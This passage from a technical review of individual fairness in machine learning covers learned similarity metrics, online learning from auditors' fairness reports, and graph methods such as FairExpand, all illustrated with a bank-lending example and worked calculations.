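2 / (1 + exp[d(x, y)²]),

which is 1 at distance 0, about 0.54 at distance 1 and about 0.04 at distance 2. The method then finds the K under which the observed labels are most probable. EXPLORE gets less information than FACE from a good group, but it copes better with inconsistent labels.

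The paper's two experiments used no human judgments of pairs. One used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text and often reproduce social stereotypes. FACE treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group. EXPLORE used 50,000 random pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as not comparable. The researchers then ran standard tests for seven unwanted associations, such as between African-American names and unpleasant words. With EXPLORE, and with FACE set to ignore 50 directions, five of the seven were no longer statistically significant, while three harmless associations, such as between flowers and pleasant words, remained. Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female ones.

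The other experiment predicted whether each of the 48,842 people in the Adult data set earned more than $50,000. The labels for EXPLORE came from a rule that treated a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same income bracket, and any two people in different brackets as not comparable. This makes the outcome the measure of similarity, which Gillen and colleagues warned against. When a model was trained to be fair under the learned metric, the consistency of its predictions after changes to a person's recorded gender and race rose from 0.865 to 0.987. Accuracy, averaged over the two income brackets, fell from 82.9 to 79.4 per cent. The experiment shows that a learned metric can change a model's behaviour, but not that people would agree with the metric.

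### Learning from noisy comparisons alone

Olson and colleagues use only triplet queries and allow for mistaken answers. In their Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge names j, not k, as more similar to i is

1 / (1 + exp[d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²]).

The judges' mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how much larger one distance is than another. Exact answers would show only which is larger. If every distance were ten times as large, the differences between squared distances would be a hundred times as large, and judges would hardly ever be wrong.

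This sets a scale for the distances, but not the scale of the bank's scores. If distances ran from 0 to 1, squared distances could differ by at most 1, and judges would be right at most 73 per cent of the time, even in the easiest comparisons. Careful judges would do better than that, so the fitted distances would be larger than 1. Triplet answers can't determine how large a score gap one unit of distance permits, so somebody still has to decide that.

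Olson and colleagues assume that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance whose table K has a low rank r. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Set aside the tenth of the people with the most extreme features, measured by the length of the feature list.
2. For each remaining person i, estimate everyone else's distance from i. An existing ranking method does this with a random walk that tends to move to people whom judges found further from i. The more often the walk visits someone, the further away they are. The logarithm of the visiting rate gives the squared distance plus an unknown constant, which is the same for everyone compared with i.
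3. Remove these constants by centring the table of estimates, then find the r combinations of features that best account for the result. This is the spectral initialization, named after the eigenvectors used to find the combinations.
4. Improve this first estimate by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that makes the judges' answers more probable.

From a bad starting point, gradient descent might progress very slowly or stop in the wrong place. Close to the true weights, however, the function it minimizes is shaped like a bowl, except in directions that change the weights without changing any distance. Olson and colleagues prove that with enough people, the spectral step starts the descent inside this bowl.

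After T steps with n people, the error in K is, with high probability, at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

The first term is the error left by stopping the descent early, and the second comes from the limited data. For 100 people, the second term is 0.01, and the first falls below it after five steps. In practice more steps may be needed, because the proof shows only that each step removes some fixed share of the remaining error. The experiments used 200 steps.

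As calculated above, an error of 0.01 in K can still mean an error of 0.1 in the distance between two nearly identical people. Halving that distance error requires reducing the error in K to a quarter, which takes four times as many people.

### Simulated judges and two measures of fairness

Olson and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on five real data sets, covering employment, moving house, credit card default, diabetes and crime in local communities. Each time, they drew a random metric of rank 3 and simulated the judges' answers from the Bradley–Terry model. The simulated judges therefore behaved exactly as the theory assumes, and the true metric had the form the method fits.

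The estimate approached the true metric quickly in all settings. The researchers then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and measured its fairness under both metrics. Their preferred measure is the average ratio between the model's error on each person and its error on a similar person chosen to increase that error. A value close to 1 means that small, irrelevant changes do little harm. They also divide the gap between two people's outputs by the distance between those people and report the largest result, which corresponds to the original Lipschitz condition.

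| Data | Average error ratio, estimated metric | Average error ratio, true metric | Largest gap ÷ distance, estimated metric | Largest gap ÷ distance, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, moderately correlated features | 0.999 | 1.002 | 13.6 | 26.1 |
| Credit card default | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 1.001 | 1.000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Community crime | 1.110 | 1.183 | 6.2 | 5.9 |

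The average ratios agree to within 1 per cent everywhere except in the crime data, where they differ by about 6 per cent. This agreement is weaker support for the learned metric than it seems, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same output would score close to 1 under any metric. The experiments also did not include a model trained on a deliberately wrong metric for comparison.

The largest ratios agree much less well. In the first row, the largest ratio of gap to distance is 13.6 under the estimated metric, but the true figure is 26.1. Olson and colleagues attribute such differences to the instability of a maximum over all pairs, especially when the distance in the denominator is small. That is a good reason to report an average as well, but the Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair, and it matters most when the distance is small.

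### How many comparisons are necessary

The theory behind the 1/n term assumes that judges answer a constant share of all possible triplets. For 100 people there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ordered triplets. Swapping j and k gives the same question, so 485,100 are distinct. For 1,000 people there are almost a billion ordered triplets. The artificial data had 120 people, and the simulated judges answered half of the ordered triplets, about 842,500. At ten seconds per answer, this would take a human judge 2,340 hours, more than a year of full-time work. If the bank quadrupled the number of people to halve the distance error for its most similar pairs, it would need 64 times as many answers.

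A table with 57 free numbers should not require so many answers. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) studies the K that best fits a random sample of triplet answers. If the features vary equally in all directions, the number of answers needed to predict further answers well grows roughly as the rank times the number of features, which is 60 here. The paper's bound on this number depends on the number of people only through a logarithm. With 20 features, going from 120 people to 12,000 multiplies the bound by about 3.5, while the number of triplets grows by a factor of a million.

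They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. This remains true if the panel knows that only a few features matter but not which ones, although that knowledge helped slightly in some of their simulations. Their main bound concerns predicting answers, whereas Olson and colleagues prove that a particular algorithm gets close to K itself. Still, the comparison suggests that the cubic growth comes from how the 2026 analysis samples triplets, not from the difficulty of learning the metric.

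A panel could also choose each question based on earlier answers, as Ilvento's sorting does. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (2023) cites a result for noisy triplet queries chosen this way. Even without recorded features, the number of queries needed to locate n people in a space of d dimensions grows only as n log n, multiplied by d⁸. With three dimensions, d⁸ is 6,561, so this approach saves questions only in large pools.

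### Errors that more answers cannot remove

Lahoti and colleagues' example of a recruiter comparing researchers from two fields shows what happens when a feature is missing. Suppose the recruiter considers 40 citations in programming languages equal to 100 in machine learning. If the file doesn't record a researcher's field, the estimated distance between someone with 40 citations and someone with 100 is the same whether or not they work in the same field. But the recruiter might put the distance at 0 when the first works in programming languages and the second in machine learning, and at 0.6 when both work in machine learning. Any single estimate is then wrong by at least 0.3 for one of these pairs, and more answers from the recruiter can't reduce that minimum. The bank can't subtract the error either, because it doesn't know how large the error is.

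Recording the field solves the problem if the difference between the fields is always 60 citations. But suppose machine learning researchers collect 2.5 times as many citations at every level, so that 40 citations in programming languages correspond to 100 in machine learning, and 80 correspond to 200. If citations and field are the only features, a Mahalanobis distance that is zero for both of these matched pairs must be zero for every pair of people. The distance depends only on differences between people's feature values, but here the fields differ by a ratio. Replacing citations with their logarithm would fix this, because equal ratios become equal differences, but somebody would have to notice the problem first.

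A more flexible formula reduces the need for such insight. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends the theory of triplet queries to Mahalanobis distances computed on possibly infinitely many nonlinear functions of the features. Its guarantees also cover new people from the same population, while Jain and colleagues consider a fixed set of people. But these guarantees depend on a limit to the complexity of the true metric, and no function of the recorded features can recover a fact missing from the file.

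Disagreement among judges causes a similar problem. If half of a panel cares only about income and the other half only about debt, no single K describes both halves. The fitted table will weight both features and may describe a view of similarity that nobody on the panel holds.

A bank could look for these failures by asking many judges about the same triplet. Suppose 45 out of 50 say that Ana is more similar to Mia than to Ben, but the fitted metric puts Mia and Ben equally far from Ana. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judges should have split about evenly, so random mistakes are very unlikely to explain the result. If many triplets show the same pattern, the formula or the features are probably wrong.

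Such a test needs human answers to triplet queries, and none of these three methods has been tried on such answers. Wang and colleagues fit Mahalanobis distances to human judgments, but they derived their triplets from ratings instead of asking people for comparisons.

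## Learning from reported violations while decisions are being made

The methods described so far collect people's judgments first and train a model afterwards. A bank with applicants already waiting could instead start lending at once, let an auditor object to particular decisions, and correct its model as the objections come in. The auditor never has to state a distance or compare two distances. However, some applicants receive unfair scores before anybody objects.

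### Rounds, violations and regret

In this setting, k applicants arrive in each of T rounds, and every round has the same steps:

1. The bank fixes a policy π, a rule that gives any applicant x a score π(x).
2. The k applicants arrive and receive their scores.
3. The auditor looks at the applicants and their scores, and reports unfair pairs or nothing.
4. The bank finds out who repaid and updates its policy.

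As before, a pair is a violation if its score gap exceeds the auditor's unstated distance by more than α, the auditor's sensitivity.

The theory measures accuracy by regret:

regret = the bank's expected errors over all rounds − the expected errors of the best fair policy.

If Ana scores 0.81 and repays, she adds 0.19 to the bank's expected errors. In most versions of the theory, the best fair policy is the most accurate single policy that would have drawn no objection in any round.

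The bank wants both its regret and its number of rounds with violations to grow more slowly than T, so that the average of each per round shrinks towards zero. Achieving both goals together is difficult, though either is easy alone. A policy that gives everybody the same score never causes a violation, and a bank that ignores the auditor can use a standard learning algorithm with low regret. The guarantees below hold even if applicants arrive in the worst possible order, so they cover a changing economy and applicants who adapt to the bank's policy.

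### An auditor who reports every violation

Gillen and colleagues make three strong assumptions: the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, the expected return on each applicant is a weighted sum of their features, and the auditor reports every pair whose difference in treatment exceeds the distance between them, even slightly.

With ten applicants per round there are 45 pairs, and the algorithm keeps a separate distance estimator for each. In every round it guesses all 45 distances and chooses the most profitable scores that respect the guesses. If the auditor reports a pair, the guess for that pair was too high. If the auditor doesn't report a pair whose scores were as far apart as the guess allowed, the guess was not too high. If an unreported pair's scores were closer than that, the bank learns nothing about the guess and leaves the estimator unchanged.

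The Mahalanobis assumption limits how much there is to learn. With m features, the squared distance depends on m² unknown weights, so each estimator can make only a limited number of large mistakes. The total number of violations larger than some size v is at most a constant times

k²m² log(m/v),

however long the bank operates. For ten applicants, ten features and v = 0.1, this is about 46,000 pairs before constants, out of 450,000 pairs in 10,000 rounds. The number grows with the logarithm of T only if v has to shrink as T grows, which the regret guarantee requires.

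The regret grows roughly as √T because the bank has to learn which applicants are profitable. Gillen and colleagues show that if the bank already knew this, its regret would grow only logarithmically, so under these assumptions learning the metric adds little regret. Their benchmark is also demanding, since it uses the best fair scores for each round separately instead of one policy for all rounds.

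### Turning a reported pair into a penalty

In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022) need the auditor to report only one violating pair in each round that contains a violation, rather than a complete list. The distance doesn't have to be a Mahalanobis distance or satisfy the triangle inequality, and it may change from round to round.

Such a report gives the bank very little information. If the auditor objects to scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the bank doesn't know whether 0.7 and 0.4 would have been acceptable. Bechavod and colleagues therefore turn each report into artificial training data instead of estimating distances.

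Suppose ten people apply in a round, and Ana and Ben score 0.81 and 0.58. The auditor thinks their scores should differ by at most 0.05 and reports any pair whose gap exceeds its allowed difference by more than 0.15. Ana and Ben's gap of 0.23 is 0.18 too large, so the auditor reports them. The bank compares itself with policies whose excess is never above 0.05, and ε is the difference between the two limits on excess, 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The learner then adds C copies of Ana's file labelled "defaulted" and C copies of Ben's labelled "repaid", where C is at least (k + 1)/ε, or (10 + 1)/0.10 = 110 here. It passes the 10 real records and 220 artificial ones to an ordinary online learning algorithm that has no fairness rule.

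On the artificial records, the bank's expected errors are 110 × 0.81 + 110 × 0.42 = 135.3. If Ana and Ben had the same score, whatever it was, the total would be 110. In general, the total is 110 × (1 + gap), so the learner can reduce these errors only by narrowing or reversing the gap. The penalty applies to the whole gap because the learner has no information about how much of it the auditor would allow.

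A policy in the comparison class gives Ana and Ben a gap of at most 0.10, and so makes at most 121 errors on the artificial records. The bank makes at least 14.3 more. Even if the bank made no errors on the ten real applicants and the other policy was wrong about all of them, the bank would still make at least 4.3 more errors in the round. The choice of C ensures that the bank makes at least one more error than the other policy in every round with a reported violation. An algorithm with low regret on the enlarged data can't have many such rounds, which would limit both regret and violations to about √T.

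However, if the bank is more accurate than the best fair policy in rounds without reports, that extra accuracy could offset further violations. The original proof overlooked this, and the 2022 version adds the assumption that the bank has no such advantage. Bechavod and colleagues consider the assumption plausible if the auditor's idea of similarity fits the outcomes well, or if applicants are similar from round to round.

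Under the same assumption, they also give a fairness guarantee for future applicants, provided that applicants arrive at random from one population. The bank can average all the policies it has used and apply the average to newcomers. Suppose it has used 10,000 policies, and the shares of pairs that each one treats unfairly add up to 100. The average policy can exceed a pair's limit by more than 0.1 only if over 1,000 of the policies treated that pair unfairly, which can be true of at most a tenth of all pairs. The guarantee has the same general form as Rothblum and Yona's for a fully known metric, although here the learner is never given a distance.

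### Panels instead of a single auditor

Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, replace the single auditor with a panel, arguing that stakeholders are unlikely to trust one person's judgment. They count a decision as a violation when at least a chosen share of the panel objects, which can range from one member to all of them. Bechavod (2024) extends this to any monotone rule, meaning that an extra objection never cancels a violation. For example, a rule could require an objection from either a particular member or any four of five members.

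A panel of auditors doesn't need a new algorithm, because for any one pair it acts exactly like one of its members. Suppose five auditors would put Ana and Ben at distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.40, and α is 0.03. The first three object to a gap of 0.23, because it exceeds their distances by more than α. Whenever one auditor objects, everyone with a smaller distance objects too, so only six patterns of objection are possible, not 32. Under majority voting, the panel finds a violation exactly when the third auditor does, at any gap above 0.21. A different member may be decisive for another pair. The decisive distances for all pairs may not form a metric, but the method of Bechavod and colleagues doesn't require them to.

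Panels increase the work of auditing. If any member can veto, each can stop after naming one pair. Bechavod points out that under majority voting, members must list all their objections. Otherwise, three members who all object to the same two pairs might not all name the same one, and the panel would miss a violation that a majority recognizes. Even a lone auditor has to check many pairs before reporting that nothing is wrong. Ten applicants in each of 10,000 rounds form 450,000 pairs, although the auditor can skip those whose score gap is no larger than α.

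The auditors must also see the probabilities behind the decisions. Bechavod and Roth give an example in which a coin toss decides which of two similar people gets the good outcome. The policy is fair because each person has a 0.5 probability of getting it, but an auditor who saw only the decisions would object every time, since one person is always accepted and the other refused.

This requires more computation, because the efficient algorithms can draw one yes-or-no rule at a time from the policy but can't output its probabilities, so they have to draw many rules and show the auditor the average. For ten applicants, 10,000 rounds, α = ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, Bechavod's formula requires about 97,000 draws per round, and each draw means training a classifier. Earlier methods needed about T draws per round, or 10,000 here. The number of draws in Bechavod's formula grows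 only logarithmically with T, but in this example it is smaller than in earlier methods only when T exceeds about 113,000.

### When the bank sees only borrowers' outcomes

A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Bechavod and Roth handle this by changing how they count errors. Approving someone who repays counts as 0, approving someone who defaults counts as 1, and refusing anyone counts as 1/2. Approval is therefore better than refusal by 1/2 for a person who would repay, and worse by 1/2 for a person who would default. With ordinary errors both differences would be 1, so the new count halves every difference without changing which decision is better.

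The bank still has to estimate what it would have cost to approve the people it refused. Because its decisions are random, it can do this by giving more weight to the outcomes of unlikely approvals. If an applicant had a one-in-ten chance of a loan and got it, the result counts about ten times. These estimates are noisy, so learning is slower. The auditor's reports don't depend on repayment and still cover refused applicants.

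Bechavod and Roth give two algorithms for this setting. The first tracks every decision rule separately, which is impractical for large classes of rules. Its regret and violations both grow as T^(4/5), where T is the number of rounds. The second uses a standard training routine, but both rates worsen to T^(41/45). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,580 for the first algorithm and 4,410 for the second.

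### The trade-off between regret and violations

Bechavod improves these rates by letting the penalty for unfairness change over time. Earlier methods fix the penalty before anyone knows how strict the auditors will be. The learner may ignore the auditors if the penalty is too low, and accuracy suffers if it is too high. The new algorithm starts with no penalty and raises it after each report. With the settings in the proof, T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, each report adds about 0.0005 to the penalty's weight. In a round of ten applicants, one wrong decision adds 0.1 to the average error. The penalty for a full gap of 1 therefore matches the error from one wrong decision only after about 200 reports in quick succession.

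When the bank sees all outcomes, regret grows as √T and the number of rounds with violations grows as T^(3/4), without the assumption that Bechavod and colleagues had to add. Bechavod reports that the group's earlier method has a rate of T^(7/9) for both. When the bank sees outcomes only for people it accepts, the new rates are T^(2/3) for regret and T^(5/6) for rounds with violations.

The bank can also accept more regret in return for fewer violations. With all outcomes visible, any b from 0 to 1/4 gives

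regret of order T^(1/2 + 2b) and violations of order T^(3/4 − b).

With outcomes only for accepted people, the rates are T^(2/3 + 2b) and T^(5/6 − b), for b from 0 to 1/6. For T = 10,000, leaving out constants:

| | Regret, all outcomes seen | Rounds with violations, all outcomes seen | Regret, accepted people only | Rounds with violations, accepted people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest regret (b = 0) | 100 | 1,000 | 460 | 2,150 |
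| Equal rates (b = 1/12 or 1/18) | 460 | 460 | 1,290 | 1,290 |
| Fewest violations (b = 1/4 or 1/6) | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 460 |

When all outcomes are visible, moving from the first row to the second cuts violations by more than half but more than quadruples regret. The last row is of no practical use because its regret grows in proportion to T, and a constant classifier does no worse than that while causing no violations.

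These figures show only how the bounds grow and don't predict a bank's results. The full bound on violations also contains the factors 1/α, k^(7/4) and the logarithm of the number of rules the learner can choose from. For α = 0.1, ten applicants per round and 1,000 rules, these multiply to about 3,900. The bound then exceeds the number of rounds, T, and so guarantees nothing, until T passes roughly 200 trillion. A worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic, but none of these papers includes an experiment showing how the methods behave in practice. Bechavod leaves open how many violations are unavoidable for a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T.

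### Late reports and missing comparisons

The auditor objects only after the applicants in that round have received their decisions, so correcting the policy doesn't help them. The bounds in the table are on the number of rounds with unfair pairs, so a round with twenty such pairs counts the same as a round with one. A bank could show each batch of scores to the auditor before acting on them and correct the scores of the reported pair. But if the auditor names only one pair, others may remain, so the bank would have to ask again after each correction.

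The auditor also compares only people in the same round. If the bank processes one district's applications on Mondays and another's on Tuesdays, it can score the two districts very differently without a violation. Gillen and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that a bank should be free to improve on its early, uninformed choices. Suppose it scored Ana 0.5 in the first round, before it had any data. If constraints applied across rounds, everyone very similar to her would have to stay near 0.5, even after the bank learned that such people nearly always repay. Either the bank's regret or its number of violations would then grow in proportion to T.

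In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover more comparisons by assuming that the metric is known. In every round, their policy must satisfy the Lipschitz condition for all possible applicants, including those who haven't arrived. It could not favour one district over a similar one within a round, although a change of policy between Monday and Tuesday still could. Their algorithms never violate the condition, but with m features, where m is at least 4, regret over T rounds grows as T^((m − 2)/(m − 1)). For ten features and 10,000 rounds, that is about 3,600 before constants and logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better for one common type of distance. The policy has to change gradually between people the bank would rather accept and people it would rather refuse. The best shape for that transition depends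 on how many people of each kind there are, which the bank has to learn.

### Unreliable auditors and weak benchmarks

If the auditor reports nothing, the round counts as fair in the theory. Missing a random tenth of the rounds with violations would do limited damage, since 1,000 reported rounds would then mean about 1,110 actual ones. It is much worse for the auditor to miss one kind of violation every time. If the auditor never notices unfairness towards applicants with short credit histories, the bank can treat them unfairly in every round without a single reported violation.

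Mistaken objections do harm in a different way, by weakening the benchmark. The best fair policy has to satisfy the auditors in every round, including those in which they were wrong. Suppose they are so strict or inconsistent that only constant policies qualify, and 30 per cent of applicants default. The best constant policy approves everyone and makes 30,000 errors in 100,000 decisions. A bank with a regret of 100 could then make 30,100 errors, even if an unconstrained model would have made 20,000. Regret is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless the benchmark's error rate is reported with it.

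Regret can also be negative, since the bank may change its policy every round and break rules the benchmark must follow. In the same example, the unconstrained model would have a regret of −10,000, and its low error rate might be due entirely to violations.

It is unclear how reliable human auditors would be, and no test of these algorithms with real auditors appears to have been published. The closest evidence comes from *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (2022), which reanalyses predictions of reoffending that 400 crowd workers made in Dressel and Farid's experiment and groups defendants with similar descriptions into clusters. No worker treated similar defendants alike in every cluster, but most did so in 80 to 90 per cent of them. The workers were predicting reoffending, not looking for unfair pairs, and an auditor who sees two files side by side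 might be more consistent.

Recent work has mostly avoided the problem of getting reports from people. *Beyond Binary* (2026) studies how to balance fairness against other goals over time, but assumes that a separate monitoring step supplies a numerical loss for each goal. According to *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), organizations commonly check individual fairness after decisions are made by comparing a person's outcome with those of their nearest neighbours in the data. This check needs no human auditor, but somebody still has to choose the distance measure used to identify the neighbours.

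## Inferring similarity for pairs nobody has compared

An auditor's objections, like a panel's judgments, cover only a small share of all pairs. Chains of known pairs extend the judgments, but only to people who are already linked. A bank could also predict which unjudged pairs a judge would call similar. Its fairness rule would then cover more applicants, but some of the similarities it enforced would be guesses.

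### Placing similar people close together

Lahoti and colleagues replace each person's features with a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, chosen so that people judged similar have representations that are close together. An ordinary model then makes its predictions from the representations, and tends to give similar scores to people whose representations are close. Each number in a representation is a weighted sum of the person's features, so the representation is z = Vᵀx, where x is the list of features and V is the table of weights to be learned.

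Suppose again that a recruiter considers 40 citations in programming languages equal to 100 in machine learning. The weighted sum "citations, minus 60 for anyone in machine learning" gives both researchers a value of 40. It also gives equal values to a programming-languages researcher with 70 citations and a machine-learning researcher with 130, whom the recruiter never compared. One judgment can therefore determine how similar many other pairs are, though the recruiter might not agree with every result. Distances between these weighted sums are a kind of Mahalanobis distance, so they too are inaccurate if citation counts in the two fields differ by a ratio rather than by a fixed number.

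The method chooses V to minimize

(1 − γ) Σ N_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖² + γ Σ S_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖²,

where both sums run over all pairs. S_ij is 1 if judges called i and j similar, and 0 otherwise. N_ij is positive if the two are near neighbours in the original data, ignoring protected attributes such as race, and 0 otherwise. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the judgments count relative to the data. Putting everybody at the same point would make both sums zero, so Lahoti and colleagues add the condition VᵀV = I, which fixes the size of the weights and stops the sums from duplicating one another. A standard eigenvector calculation then finds the best V. New applicants need no judgments, because their features alone determine their representations.

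When human judges find it hard to compare people from different groups, Lahoti and colleagues rank people within each group and link those at the same level. For instance, they link the top tenth of programming-languages researchers with the top tenth of machine-learning researchers, although nobody has compared the two sets of people directly. This assumes that the two groups are equally deserving overall. For COMPAS defendants, the rankings came from the COMPAS tool's own scores, so no person judged any of the linked pairs.

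A second experiment, on violent crime in 1,993 American communities, used residents' safety ratings. About 1,500 of the communities had been rated from one to five stars, and the researchers linked those with equivalent ratings. They measured consistency, which is 1 minus the average gap between the predictions for linked communities, on communities outside the training data. Consistency was 59 per cent with ratings for a tenth of the training communities and 68 per cent with all the ratings. The method needed 30 to 40 per cent of the ratings to come close to the full result. On artificial admissions data, 600 of 360,000 possible judgments were enough for a consistency of 90 per cent, but a computer program rather than people made those judgments, and it made no errors.

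Giving more weight to residents' ratings made the crime predictions somewhat less accurate, because some places with similar ratings had different crime levels. On the artificial data, giving more weight to the simulated judge's answers made predictions more accurate, because those answers accounted for one group's inflated test scores and helped the model correct for them.

### What a zero stands for

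The second sum in the formula is a graph penalty. Many methods apply it directly to a model's outputs y, as

Σ S_ij ‖y_i − y_j‖².

If Ana and Ben are a known similar pair with scores of 0.81 and 0.58, they add 0.23², or about 0.053, to the penalty, and twice that if the sum counts both (Ana, Ben) and (Ben, Ana). Nobody has compared Mia with Ben, so that pair adds nothing, however far apart their scores are. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SaGIF*, describe the penalty as a relaxation of the Lipschitz condition. The penalty keeps the total across pairs small, so one large gap can remain if most others are narrow.

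A 0 can mean either that a pair is dissimilar or that nobody has judged it. This ambiguity does limited harm in the penalty itself, because the penalty neither pulls an unjudged pair together nor pushes it apart.

Other methods treat pairs with no similarity link as dissimilar. *GFairHint* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the main model an extra list of numbers about each person, called a fairness hint. A second model produces the hints by learning to predict which pairs are linked, and its training pushes the hints of unlinked pairs apart. This makes sense if someone has supplied the similarity of every pair, as Xu and colleagues assume. If most pairs are unjudged, the main model learns from the hints to separate people whom a judge might have called similar.

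REDRESS, a 2021 method by Dong and colleagues, ranks everyone by their similarity to a given person and tries to reproduce that ranking in the model's outputs. Xu and colleagues note that this works poorly with yes-or-no judgments of similarity, because many people tie. For example, if only one person is known to be similar to the given person, everyone else ties for last place.

### FairExpand: predicting more links, then training again

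*FairExpand* tries to fill in the missing links. It works on data that already form a network, such as papers connected by citations, and uses a graph neural network, which predicts a node's category from its own features and those of its neighbours. The similarity graph is a separate network over the same nodes. In the experiments it started with just 20 or 50 known pairs, and the method then ran for 15 rounds:

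1. Train the graph neural network to predict categories, adding half the graph penalty on the current similarity links to its prediction loss.
2. Use the resulting representations to train a second model, which estimates how likely any two nodes are to be similar.
3. Add ten links to the similarity graph: the eight most probable ones and two chosen at random.
4. Return to the first step, starting from the weights already learned.

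The second model, PULL, comes from *Accurate Link Prediction for Edge-Incomplete Graphs via PU Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024). "PU" stands for positive and unlabelled, because the method treats known links as positive examples and every other pair as unlabelled instead of negative. PULL gives each unlabelled pair a probability of being linked, adds the most probable links to the graph, and trains again on the result. Within FairExpand, PULL's training still draws unlinked pairs as negative examples, so it still treats unjudged pairs as dissimilar, though less strongly.

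To save time, PULL considers only pairs that include one of the 100 nodes with the most links. It uses these nodes because well-connected nodes in real networks tend to gain further connections. That is plausible for friendships, where many links suggest a sociable person, but it may not hold in a graph of judged pairs, where somebody may have many links only because the panel happened to look at their file often.

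With so few known pairs, PULL by itself linked almost nobody new. It connected nodes that already had a similarity link and gave all other pairs a probability of 0.5. FairExpand therefore adds random links to reach parts of the data with no similarity judgments.

### Results on six networks

The experiments used four academic networks, a network of Amazon purchases and the social network Flickr. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and then the bias, which is the graph penalty computed on test nodes with their full similarity information. The middle column shows InFoRM, an earlier method that applies the penalty to known pairs and adds no links.

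| Network | No fairness penalty | Known pairs only | FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 / 32,624 | 0.88 / 8,021 | 0.78 / 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 62,277 | 0.85 / 8,982 | 0.81 / 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 / 10,506 | 0.38 / 906 | 0.42 / 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 / 2,094 | 0.86 / 1,526 | 0.86 / 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 360 | 0.85 / 239 | 0.85 / 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 / 111 | 0.75 / 126 | 0.76 / 77 |

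On Coauthor, penalizing 50 known pairs removed 75 per cent of the bias and lowered F1 by 0.04, while expansion removed 91 per cent but lowered F1 by 0.14. On Cora, expansion left slightly more bias than known pairs alone, although the difference was smaller than the variation between repetitions. In a separate test in the same paper, known pairs alone left a bias of 295 on Cora, which would make expansion the better of the two.

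Methods built for full similarity information gave erratic results. GFairHint kept an F1 of 0.91 on Coauthor, but its bias was 657,745, about twenty times that of the network with no fairness penalty. REDRESS's F1 fell to 0.32 on Coauthor, and its bias reached 1.8 million on Flickr. When Xu and colleagues tested GFairHint with every similarity available, it was the fairest method in 12 of 15 comparisons, so the missing pairs are a likely cause of its poor results here.

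Lahoti and colleagues' method, which was designed for partial judgments, removed nearly all the bias on every network but lost much of the accuracy, with an F1 of 0.46 on Coauthor. It does not use the citation or purchase links that the other methods use. The researchers also ran it with its original settings but tuned FairExpand's for each network.

### How much the guessed links contribute

In these experiments, the researchers used a formula to decide which pairs were similar, rather than asking people to judge them. They called two nodes similar if the cosine similarity of their features was close to 1, then hid all but a few of the similar pairs. The method therefore had to recover a formula applied to its input data. Human judgments may also depend on facts missing from the data, or on a moral view that no feature expresses.

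Even formulas for similarity can give conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues listed the ten nodes most similar to each node in three academic networks, first by features and then by connections. For most nodes, the two lists had little in common. Two students may have the same friends but very different backgrounds, and we can't tell from the data which of these matters for a particular decision.

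FairExpand did pass one harder test, in which half of the features defined similarity and the model received only the other half. Expansion left less bias than using the known pairs alone on all six networks, including Cora, where bias was 136 with expansion and 173 without it. On Coauthor, bias was 4,023 with expansion and 13,400 without it, but expansion also had a lower F1 score (0.86 versus 0.92). The two halves may still be strongly correlated, but this test is better evidence for the method than the main results.

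The random links are harder to defend. Each one trains the model to treat two nodes alike, although no judge has compared them and no model has predicted that they are similar. On Coauthor, only about one training pair in 7,700 meets the experiment's threshold for similarity, so a random link almost always joins two nodes that don't meet it. If the nodes were loan applicants, the bank would be making scores more similar for people who may have nothing relevant in common.

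The random links also account for nearly all the nodes that the method adds beyond those in the known pairs. On Cora, the 20 known pairs involve at most 40 papers. Two random links in each of 15 rounds can add up to 60 more, for a total of 100, and the published figures imply a final total of at most about 105. PULL without random links added none. On Coauthor, the final similarity graph contains no more than about 175 of 18,333 nodes, or 1 per cent. Any gain in fairness for the remaining nodes has to come through the weights that the network applies to all nodes.

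Bias nevertheless fell much further with random links than without them. On Coauthor, it was 5,141 with PULL alone and 2,780 with random links added. The method may have spread knowledge about similarity, or pulling arbitrary pairs together may have shrunk differences everywhere, including those between similar nodes. The paper doesn't test a version with only random links, which would help to separate these explanations.

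The bias measure cannot distinguish them either, because it depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying every output on Coauthor by 0.29 would reduce the bias from 32,624 to about 2,780. If the model picks the category with the largest output, no prediction would change. GFairHint's very large bias may also partly reflect larger outputs.

To combine accuracy and fairness, *FairExpand* uses a balance score:

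0.7 × share of F1 kept + 0.3 × share of bias removed.

A model with no fairness penalty would score 0.7, since it keeps all of its F1 and removes no bias. FairExpand's reported scores range from 0.73 to 0.88 and are the highest on every network except Flickr, where Lahoti and colleagues' method scores 0.01 higher.

However, these scores do not all follow from the paper's other results. Applying the formula to the published averages gives:

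| Network | Known pairs only, reported | Known pairs only, recalculated | FairExpand, reported | FairExpand, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
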